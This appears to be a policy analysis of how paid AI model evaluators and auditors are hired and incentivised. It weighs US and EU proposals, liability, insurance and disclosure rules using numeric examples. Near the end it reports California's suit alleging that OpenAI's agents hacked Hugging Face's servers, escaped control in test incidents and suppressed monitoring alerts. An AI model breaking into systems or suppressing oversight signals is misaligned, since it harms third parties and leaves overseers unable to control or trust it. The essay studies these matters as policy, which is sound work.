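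The evaluators with the most to gain are the hardest to study. METR publishes its reviews and describes its conflicts of interest, while Alice won't say which models it has tested. The available cases are therefore probably more reassuring than a random sample would be. Anthropic appears in so many of these cases partly because it has published so much about its dealings with evaluators. A developer that published nothing would look better than it deserved.

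The most useful comparison would be between paid and unpaid tests, provided both teams had the same access and deadline. Developers already give several outside teams access to a model before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this wouldn't require a new kind of test. One comparison would prove little because the teams would differ in skill as well as funding, but a few dozen could reveal a consistent difference.

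## Would changing who hires and pays evaluators help?

Changing who hires and pays evaluators would probably make their reports more honest, as long as someone also checked their work. It would do less to make developers fix known faults when repairs cost them more than the harm does. Most plans under discussion in the United States would still let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

### The White House Accord

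On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should put controls on its models, form an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and give the results to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as asking the companies to police themselves.

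*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31, but that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies' minimum standards for their technical controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before there are criteria to audit against. If they help write the criteria, they will later be checking their own work.

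A board committee could help by hiring the evaluator itself, as audit committees at American public companies hire financial auditors. The executives in charge of a release could then not so easily fire an evaluator who criticized the model. But directors answer to shareholders, and much of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people.

### Auditors who want stricter rules

Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who can do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, clear methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent review of the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026),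 a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them.

Both stand to gain from stricter rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it clients and keep out some competitors. Depending on its wording, the rule might also keep out research groups such as METR, which know a great deal about AI models but are not certification firms. Desai does accept that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

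Auditors can still undercut each other, as the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat showed. Customers also can't easily spot weak auditors, because most AI evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, according to *Audit Cards* (2025).

### Who would choose the verifier?

Several American proposals would add a government check on who can act as an evaluator.

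| Plan | Who could act as evaluator | What developers would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Not defined | Hire an auditor voluntarily | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | IVOs with a federal licence | Hire an IVO, if they are very large | In House committees |
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies accredited by the state attorney general | Meet a body's standards in return for legal protection | Failed in 2026 |
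| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | Seek a certificate that helps in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, without a licence | Undergo periodic evaluations | Anthropic plans to revise it |

According to LawAI's account of the state schemes, Virginia has also told a state commission to study the idea. California did pass its other IVO law, which is voluntary for developers. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the IVO model and backed SB 813, takes no money from corporations. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, certification is voluntary and works as a seal of approval. A voluntary seal can attract less trustworthy companies, as TRUSTe's did, so its value depends heavily on how carefully the IVO examines applicants.

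The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these plans. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since July 23, when its sponsors introduced it and the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

The bill would create two kinds of evaluator. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO to judge whether that framework is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and so avoid the IVO requirement.

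*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule on payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

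Even if the developer must pay the full fee whatever the report says, the evaluator has a financial reason to be gentle. Suppose it charges 10 a year and has a 90% chance of keeping the client after a gentle report, but only a 60% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs it an average of 3 in next year's fees. A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would delay most of this pressure until the final year.

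Every six months, an IVO would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would therefore have trouble hiding a report, and couldn't collect several and show the government only the best one. It could still ask around beforehand and hire the IVO that seemed least demanding.

King expects competition to improve quality because no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Developers who wanted an accurate assessment would avoid incompetent IVOs. But careful testing takes time and money, so the most thorough IVOs could also lose business. In Chile, car inspection firms competed for drivers by becoming more lenient.

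Anthropic's draft is weaker in several ways. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but they would hold no licence that the department could revoke for bad work. Safety advocates criticized the draft after Politico published it in October, and one article argued that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic has reportedly said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

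If developers keep paying their auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms of engagement. Standard terms would prevent a developer from favoring an auditor that asked for less access or a narrower test, but the developer could still favor one with a reputation for lenient conclusions. This is perhaps why they also want other payment models explored urgently.

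### What would each reform change?

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each reform would remove the five incentives described earlier if it worked as intended and nobody captured it.

| Reform | Repeat business | Lenient reports | Approving releases | Selling remedies | Charging for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned evaluators | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Pooled fund | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
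| Public evaluators | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on selling advice | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Rotation | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Licensing and inspection | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Problems with release approvals are hard to fix because even an honest evaluator can reassure a board with a test that was too narrow. Changing who hires and pays evaluators helps with this only if someone other than the developer also decides what they test.

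### Assigned evaluators

An evaluator that can't gain or lose a client through its report has little commercial reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, a set of reforms that included random assignment made auditors more honest.

Assigning evaluators would also make repeat business less tempting. In the earlier patching example, endless patching brought the evaluator four extra tests at 4 each, or 16. If a public body instead picked one of five evaluators at random each year, the evaluator that did the first test could expect to do only a fifth of the other four, so endless patching would bring it an extra 3.2 on average. The five evaluators together would still take in 16 more if the developer kept patching, so they might all be slow to question the practice.

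The main drawback of assigning evaluators is lost time. A newly assigned evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and every evaluator on the list needs secure arrangements for handling unreleased models. The assigned team may also be worse at the job than the one the developer would have picked.

Developers would want the right to reject an evaluator that had a poor security record or worked closely with a competitor, and some of these objections would be fair. But if a developer could reject any two of five proposed evaluators without giving a reason, every evaluator would try to please developers to avoid being rejected. So the body that assigns evaluators would have to judge each objection.

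### A pooled fund

In 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that developers pay into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

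Six such companies would raise between $60 million and $300 million for the fund. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in evaluation averages at least $400 million a year, so a single developer's private arrangement could be larger than the whole fund.

The fund could also buy a newly discovered attack once and share it with every contributor, which could stop evaluators from selling the same attack to one developer after another. The proposal puts an independent nonprofit in charge partly because competitors that pool money and share information may worry about antitrust law.

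Capital spending is an awkward basis for the fee. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so it might pay much less than a rival that trained a similar model in its own data centers. A fee based on the total cost of training would avoid this.

A voluntary fund would be vulnerable to its largest contributors. If six developers paid equal shares, one that disliked a report could leave and cut the fund's income by a sixth. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own industry body, provide the initial money, which could give the industry a lot of influence over the founding rules. A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to leave, but it would need legislation. Evaluators would also depend on the fund's managers, and one that fell out with them could lose most of its work at once.

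### Public evaluators

European law goes further than the American plans by letting a public authority choose the evaluator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to help. The EU's separate code of practice requires outside assessments in some situations but leaves developers to arrange them.

The Commission's draft rules of March 2026 would give these evaluations unusually good access. According to Uuk's (2026) *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Commission could demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its hosting infrastructure and any access the developer gives its own employees. It could also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which would make it harder for the developer to study the tests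 and adjust its model to pass them.

The draft's independence rules are weaker. The Commission would look at an expert's shared ownership, staff and contracts with developers over the previous 12 months, but would only have to take these ties into account. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five. Uuk points out that the AI draft also leaves out research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards.

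Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, proposes a compromise. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer as long as they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. Evaluators would also have to wait a year after their appointment before working for a developer, to keep them from writing favorable reports in the hope of a job.

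Taxpayers normally pay for public evaluators. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. King argues that Congress should invest heavily in the center even if it has no regulatory role.

Public evaluators don't need fees from developers, but they do need a budget, which politicians can cut. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to win, or may depend on their models itself. Britain was reportedly reluctant to challenge the evaluation of truck recorders, and an AI agency could be just as reluctant to embarrass a company that its government was promoting abroad.

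### Bans on selling advice

Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud. Banning evaluators from selling advice to the clients they audit would remove the pressure to overlook problems in order to keep consulting fees. It would also remove the temptation to find faults that the evaluator can charge to repair.

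The ban would need careful wording. The FRONTIER Act's rule against financial interests clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not cover a company like Accenture, which sells services based on the model it evaluates. The ban would also have to cover sister companies, because an evaluator could move its consulting business into one.

Separating evaluation from repair would waste some useful knowledge, because the people who find a fault often understand best how to repair it. In the laboratory experiment with doctors and patients, separating diagnosis from treatment increased undertreatment. A sensible rule might let evaluators explain the cause of a fault in their reports but forbid them to sell the repair.

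A ban on consulting doesn't change the fees for the evaluation itself. An evaluator that earns all its money from testing may even be more afraid of losing a testing client than one with a large consulting business elsewhere.

### Rotation

Koivula and Tlaie also suggest replacing an evaluator after a set number of years, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. With a three-year limit, the evaluator in the patching example would receive at most 12 from a developer that kept patching, so it would gain 8 from bad advice instead of 16. The next evaluator might also expose the repeated patching if it could read the earlier reports.

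Rotation is easy to administer, but it loses much of the experience evaluators have built up. METR's team inside Anthropic will presumably understand the company much better after two years than after two months. If evaluators get only a few days with each model, a new team could spend much of that time learning how to run its tests.

Rotation is also easy to get around. Two evaluators could take turns with the same developer for decades, each staying friendly in the hope of being rehired. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Rotation therefore seems able to supplement assignment but not replace it.

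### Licensing and inspecting evaluators

Supporters of IVOs accept that developers will pay the IVOs, and rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep the IVOs honest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry, failed to follow its approved plan, used obsolete methods, or had verified a model that turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk.

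In that case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to report the faults they find, much like the vigilant incentives that take money back from evaluators who miss unsafe conduct. It might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every trivial weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

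The threat works only if the government discovers what IVOs miss. If six developers each needed an assessment every six months, four IVOs sharing the work equally would do three assessments each per year. With so few cases, the government would need a long time to tell a careless IVO from an unlucky one. But it could repeat a quarter of all assessments by doing only three a year, although each might be a large job.

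Losing its licence would also be almost the only penalty an IVO could face. According to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, except over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

The record of the Common Criteria laboratories suggests that regulators may hesitate to revoke a licence, their most severe penalty. If only two IVOs could assess the largest developers, revoking one's licence would leave the other to do all of those assessments. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to impose.

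Brundage and colleagues propose a separate "auditor of auditors", modeled on the nonprofit board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would need experts, many of whom would probably come from the firms it inspected. The FRONTIER Act has a modest safeguard against this kind of capture. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

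### Are there enough independent evaluators?

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that talent isn't lacking. They say METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and a law that required and rewarded independent evaluation would attract more people. Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield helped develop the theory of regulatory markets, so both have long supported the idea. Uuk is less optimistic and describes the pool of qualified candidates as very limited.

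Both views could be right at different times. A guaranteed market would probably produce more evaluators within several years, but the companies in the White House Accord are supposed to hire auditors within weeks. Many of the best candidates have recently worked for a developer, and strict independence rules would exclude them just as demand was rising. That is a good reason to phase the rules in, though temporary exemptions tend to become permanent.

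Evaluators could also work in groups. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, and the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for all of it. For example, an accounting firm could check the developer's records while a small research group tested the model. The independence rules would have to apply to the research group too, or a group with close ties to the developer could do the most important tests.

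### What happens after an honest report?

The factories in Gujarat cut pollution mostly where the regulator was likely to punish them. An accurate report on an AI model could likewise lead its developer to fix faults mostly where punishment is likely. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Most faults that evaluators find will be much less serious than an imminent catastrophic risk.

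Fathom strongly supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Otherwise, a developer that bears 5% of the harm from its model could fully agree with an excellent IVO report and still keep patching its model instead of closing the gaps.

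## Would liability lead developers to remove faults?

Liability would probably lead developers to remove a fault if its victims could prove what happened and the developer had enough money to pay them. It would work less well for harms that are hard to trace or too large for any company to cover. A law that shields certified models from lawsuits could undo much of the benefit, because it would give developers a reason to buy certificates from lenient evaluators.

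### Making the developer pay

Many economists and lawyers think the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. In the earlier patching example, the developer can remove the fault for 30. If 1,000 business customers each spent 0.1 to protect themselves instead, they would spend 100 in total, and bystanders would still be unprotected.

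That developer keeps patching as long as it bears less than 9% of the harm. Suppose it bears 5% through lost customers, and a new law makes it pay another 15% in damages. Patching would then cost it 45 instead of 30, so it would choose the root-cause fix for 34. The law would stop the harm even though it let victims recover only 15% of their losses. This works only because the fix is cheap. If the fix cost 60, the threshold would be 39%, and the developer would keep patching.

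Liability also gives a developer a good reason to pay for an accurate test, because the developer loses money if a lenient evaluator misleads it.

The answer depends largely on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it didn't take reasonable care, which often means it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm. The fix costs the developer 9 more than patching and prevents harm of 100, so a court that knew these figures would probably call patching negligent. But the victim would have to show that a fix was available, and outsiders seldom know whether one was. An evaluator's report recommending the fix would be strong evidence, which might make the developer reluctant to ask for such a report.

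Even full liability may not be enough when developers are racing each other, as in Bova and colleagues' model.

### How software vendors avoided liability

Software vendors have avoided most of the cost of insecure products for decades. Customers accept a licence in which the vendor promises almost nothing about the program's quality and limits damages to roughly the purchase price. People who never bought the software haven't agreed to the licence, but American courts generally don't let them sue over a defective product for purely financial losses, and most losses from security flaws are financial.

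Courts have also often treated software as a service or as information, which keeps it outside the strict liability that applies to defective products. And because a criminal usually does the damage, the vendor can argue that the criminal caused it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued since the early 2000s that vendors won't take security seriously until insecurity costs them money. Customers reward new features and early releases, while the losses from a flaw fall on whoever runs the software. Schneier objected to network owners bearing all of these losses, but he didn't want to shift them all to vendors, since attackers and careless network owners share the blame.

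In 2014 another security expert, Dan Geer, proposed making software vendors liable for the damage their products caused in normal use, unless they supplied the source code and let customers disable any part they didn't want. Vendors that met both conditions would owe customers no more than a refund.

Liability would probably slow innovation, as opponents argue. Some of the delay would be worthwhile, because fixing the root causes of faults often means releasing later. But a developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back some models that do more good than harm.

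Open-source software is a harder case because volunteers who give their code away can't afford damages and might stop sharing it. Geer's rule would largely spare them, as would a rule that puts liability on companies that build free code into products they sell. A large company that gives away an AI model to attract customers to its other services has a weaker claim to the same protection.

It can also be unclear who caused the harm. Suppose criminals trick a bank's AI agent into leaking customer records. The developer trained a model that could be tricked this way, but the bank gave the agent more access than it needed, and a contractor may have switched off a safeguard. A court can divide the blame among them, but only after a long and expensive argument between experts. Customers who each lost $200 won't sue unless they can do so as a group.

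Small firms worry about the fixed costs of liability. A $1 million legal bill hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin a startup, so liability could leave the market to a few large developers. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, but a small firm's model may do just as much damage as a large firm's.

### The American position

The Biden administration accepted much of Schneier's argument in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It called for a law that would stop vendors with market power from using contracts to escape all liability, but would protect vendors that followed recognized methods of secure development. Companies would have been responsible for the open-source code in their products, rather than the volunteers who wrote it.

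Congress didn't pass such a law under Biden, and the United States still has no general federal statute on software liability. People harmed by an AI model depend mostly on state law, such as California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Courts are still working out how these rules apply to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI go ahead, but did not decide whether the product was defective.

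### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone much further. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a revised product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software delivered as an online service and AI systems among the products covered.

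Victims have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to hand over evidence. A company can't exclude this liability in its licence, and it is still liable if a criminal exploited the flaw. It may also be liable if it failed to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe.

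The directive has large gaps, though. It entitles only individuals to compensation, for death, injury, damage to their private property and the loss of data they don't use for work, so a company whose servers an AI agent broke into would get nothing under it. It also excludes free software supplied outside any commercial activity. In most cases a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might try this defence after a new kind of jailbreak, but it would fail if an evaluator had already reported the jailbreak.

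In the patching example, suppose a quarter of the harm falls on people the directive covers, and the developer loses no customers. If a third of these people win full compensation, the developer pays for about 8% of the total harm and keeps patching. If half win, it pays for 12.5% and buys the fix. The directive's rules on evidence could therefore matter as much as its rule on fault.

### Certificates as a legal shield

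Some lawmakers have offered to protect developers from lawsuits if an approved private body certifies their models. The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers a complete defence if their model was certified when it injured somebody or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the AI that drives its cars and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. If the AI was certified, the victim's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since nobody could then show that they had caused harm on purpose. Certifiers would have competed for business, and the only penalty they faced would have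 been losing their official status. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

After these criticisms, the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could try to disprove. A committee held back this version in May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

Only the versions of SB 813 with a shield from lawsuits failed, though LawAI describes the bill itself as having failed. Legislators rewrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It is the voluntary California law on IVOs described earlier. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) examined in July contained no such shield, and the summary of the signed law from the Office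 of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, doesn't mention one.

Connecticut's law, which its governor signed in May 2026, gives certificates a much narrower role. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot program that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a developer can show a court its certificate only when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, and only if the certificate covered that risk. It can't use the certificate if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also can't use the certificate against the state's attorney general. An earlier version of the bill included a separate "safe harbor" program, but the state senate removed it.

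The patching example shows why the strength of a liability shield matters. Suppose the fix still costs 34 and the developer bears 20% of the harm, 5% through lost customers and 15% through lawsuits.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Share of harm the developer bears | Cost of patching | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 45 | Fix |
| Defeats half the claims | 12.5% | 37.5 | Fix |
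| Defeats three-quarters of the claims | 8.75% | 33.75 | Patch |
| Defeats every claim | 5% | 30 | Patch |

If a certificate defeats every liability claim, the developer can patch the fault for 30 instead of fixing its cause for 34. It would therefore pay up to 4 for a certificate from a certifier that didn't require the fix, while other people would bear harm of 95. The developer would have no reason to buy a certificate from a strict certifier, because fixing the cause would leave nothing to sue over.

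Connecticut's exceptions make a certificate less useful to a reckless developer, but developers still have an incentive to find a lenient verifier. A developer loses protection if it ignores a correction its verifier required, so it risks less by hiring a verifier that rarely requires corrections.

### The case for a shield

A voluntary system has to offer developers some benefit, or a careful developer might decide that a certificate isn't worth the trouble. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, but that for ordinary injuries and property damage, "legal clarity" and access to insurance can encourage developers to volunteer. Academics and other experts who supported the original SB 813 also argued that independent bodies could update safety standards faster than a government agency could.

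A shield can even encourage root-cause fixes when nobody knows whether they will work. In the earlier version of the example where the fix had an even chance of failing, a developer that bore 20% of the harm wouldn't try it, because patching was cheaper, at 45. Suppose that 20% comes entirely from lawsuits, and a strict certifier shields any developer that makes a serious attempt at the fix from all of them. Trying the fix then costs 44.5 on average, so the developer tries it.

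This argument works best against strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that made a serious attempt already has a good defence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so have an interest in being able to sue, made a similar point against SB 813. They argued that a company can already tell a court it followed a certifier's standards if those standards are good, and that victims shouldn't lose their case because a company followed poor ones.

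A better reason for limited protection is that evaluators' reports can become evidence against the developer that paid for them. A report listing 20 faults shows that the developer knew about them. Some developers may prefer not to know, especially where the law doesn't require a test. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting developers that promptly fix the faults an evaluator finds, while leaving them liable for known faults they ignore.

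### Would insurers be stricter?

LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Like the fire insurers that relied on Underwriters Laboratories, an insurer would want accurate tests because it has to pay the claims.

In a separate post, LawAI uses car insurance as an example. Safer driving lets insurers attract customers with lower premiums and pay out less in claims, so they offer safety training and install devices that record how people drive. Deaths per mile fell a great deal over the 20th century, but seat belts, better roads and better hospitals also contributed, so it is hard to tell how many lives insurers saved.

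Insurance can also weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose an insurer takes over the 15% of the harm that the developer would otherwise pay in damages. If the insurer can't tell a patch from a root-cause fix, it has to charge the same premium for both. The developer then pays 30 to patch or 34 to fix, plus the same premium either way, so it patches, though it would have chosen the fix without insurance. If the insurer can tell the difference and discounts the premium for a fix by more than 4 over the five years, the developer chooses the fix.

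Cyber insurance suggests that insurers would find it hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a fault at its root. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced risk rather than reducing it, because they never developed good ways to verify their clients' security. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many did begin to require basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication. So insurers can raise standards when claims are frequent and a cheap, visible precaution would prevent many of them, but a root-cause fix inside an AI model is much harder to see.

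CSIS adds that insurers often don't know which models their clients use, what for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. An insurer covering a developer directly would know which model it was insuring, but it would have very few developers to compare and no long record of claims. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, developers would have to stop releasing models or the government would have to provide it.

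Mandatory insurance would still require evaluators, but they would work for the insurer, so a developer could not directly reward them for a lenient report. A developer could still look for an undemanding insurer, and if claims took years to arrive, that insurer might win a lot of business before it discovered that its standards were too low.

### Suing the evaluator

In the earlier example of bad advice, the evaluator earned an extra 16 in fees while people other than the developer bore harm of 80. If a court made the evaluator pay a fifth of that harm, the damages would cancel out the extra fees. Victims could also sue the evaluator if the developer went bankrupt.

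In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups representing developers wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. Their members would benefit from sharing the blame with auditors, but the idea could still be right. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite by giving IVOs broad immunity.

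Even good evaluators miss faults, and if they had to pay for every one they missed, they would charge far more, test only what they felt sure about or leave the market. Small nonprofits would probably leave first. A single claim for $10 million would be 50 times the grant that pays for Apart Research's work for the EU AI Office. The large accounting firms could better afford the risk, but they don't necessarily have the best testers.

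A reasonable compromise would make evaluators liable for false statements and for skipping tests they had promised to run, but not for faults they missed despite honest testing. Capping damages at some multiple of the fee would keep small evaluators in business, but the cap would have to be high enough to make a lenient report unprofitable. This rule would not penalize an honest test that was too narrow, unless the report implied that the test covered more than it did.

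### Harms too large to pay for

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has. Even if the courts worked perfectly, its expected loss would be only $500 million, or 5% of the expected harm. Its executives may also expect the government to rescue such an important company.

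Ordinary insurance doesn't solve this, because few insurers could pay for a disaster on that scale either. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make rival developers share the remaining liability when one of them causes a catastrophe. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others and share safety research. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing fiercely.

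With five rivals of the same size, each would face the same expected loss of $500 million from this developer's risk. Together they would gain from spending up to $2.5 billion to eliminate it. Under a similar arrangement, all American nuclear reactor operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

However, a reckless developer could bankrupt a careful one. Nuclear operators also run fairly similar plants under a strict regulator, while AI developers guard their methods and would be reluctant to let competitors inspect them. An independent evaluator could instead inspect each developer for the group. Every member would have reason to want strict reports on the others, but might hope for a lenient one on itself.

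The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested another approach, in which courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. That way, a developer would pay for its risk-taking while it still had the money. Judges or juries would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe, and would probably have to rely on evaluators.

### California's suit against OpenAI

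On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

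OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also said it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims yet. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users.

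California is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, they could reach $5 billion. The state is also asking for a court order making OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Such an order could require better safeguards even if they cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

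The suit also shows how liability can discourage openness. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own announcement that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have had less evidence against a developer that had published neither.

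## Would disclosure rules help?

Disclosure rules would probably speed up repairs of known faults and make lenient or narrow evaluations easier to spot. They would do less to make expensive repairs profitable, because customers don't seem to punish companies much for security failures. The new laws on frontier AI mostly cover incidents and developers' own accounts of their testing, so readers may still not learn what an evaluator was paid or what it was forbidden to publish.

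### Flaws, reports and contracts

A disclosure rule could cover the flaws an evaluator finds, the reports it writes or the contracts it signs with developers. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each type of disclosure would weaken the five incentives described earlier.

| What is disclosed | Repeat business | Lenient reports | Approving releases | Selling remedies | Charging for secrets |
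|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| The evaluator's report | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| The contract | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Once a flaw is public, the evaluator that found it can't keep selling the discovery. Other firms can also offer a better repair than the evaluator's, and anyone can check whether the flaw returns after a patch.

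Publishing the report would show how narrow the test was. A customer could see that a clean result covered only biology. The next evaluator could also read the report and might notice repeated patching.

If the contract were disclosed, readers would see the fee, the deadline, what else the evaluator sells to the developer and whether the developer can veto publication. The pressures these terms create would remain, and readers would have to allow for them. When rating agencies had a reason to be lenient, banks partly allowed for it but later investors didn't, so disclosing contracts would probably help expert readers most.

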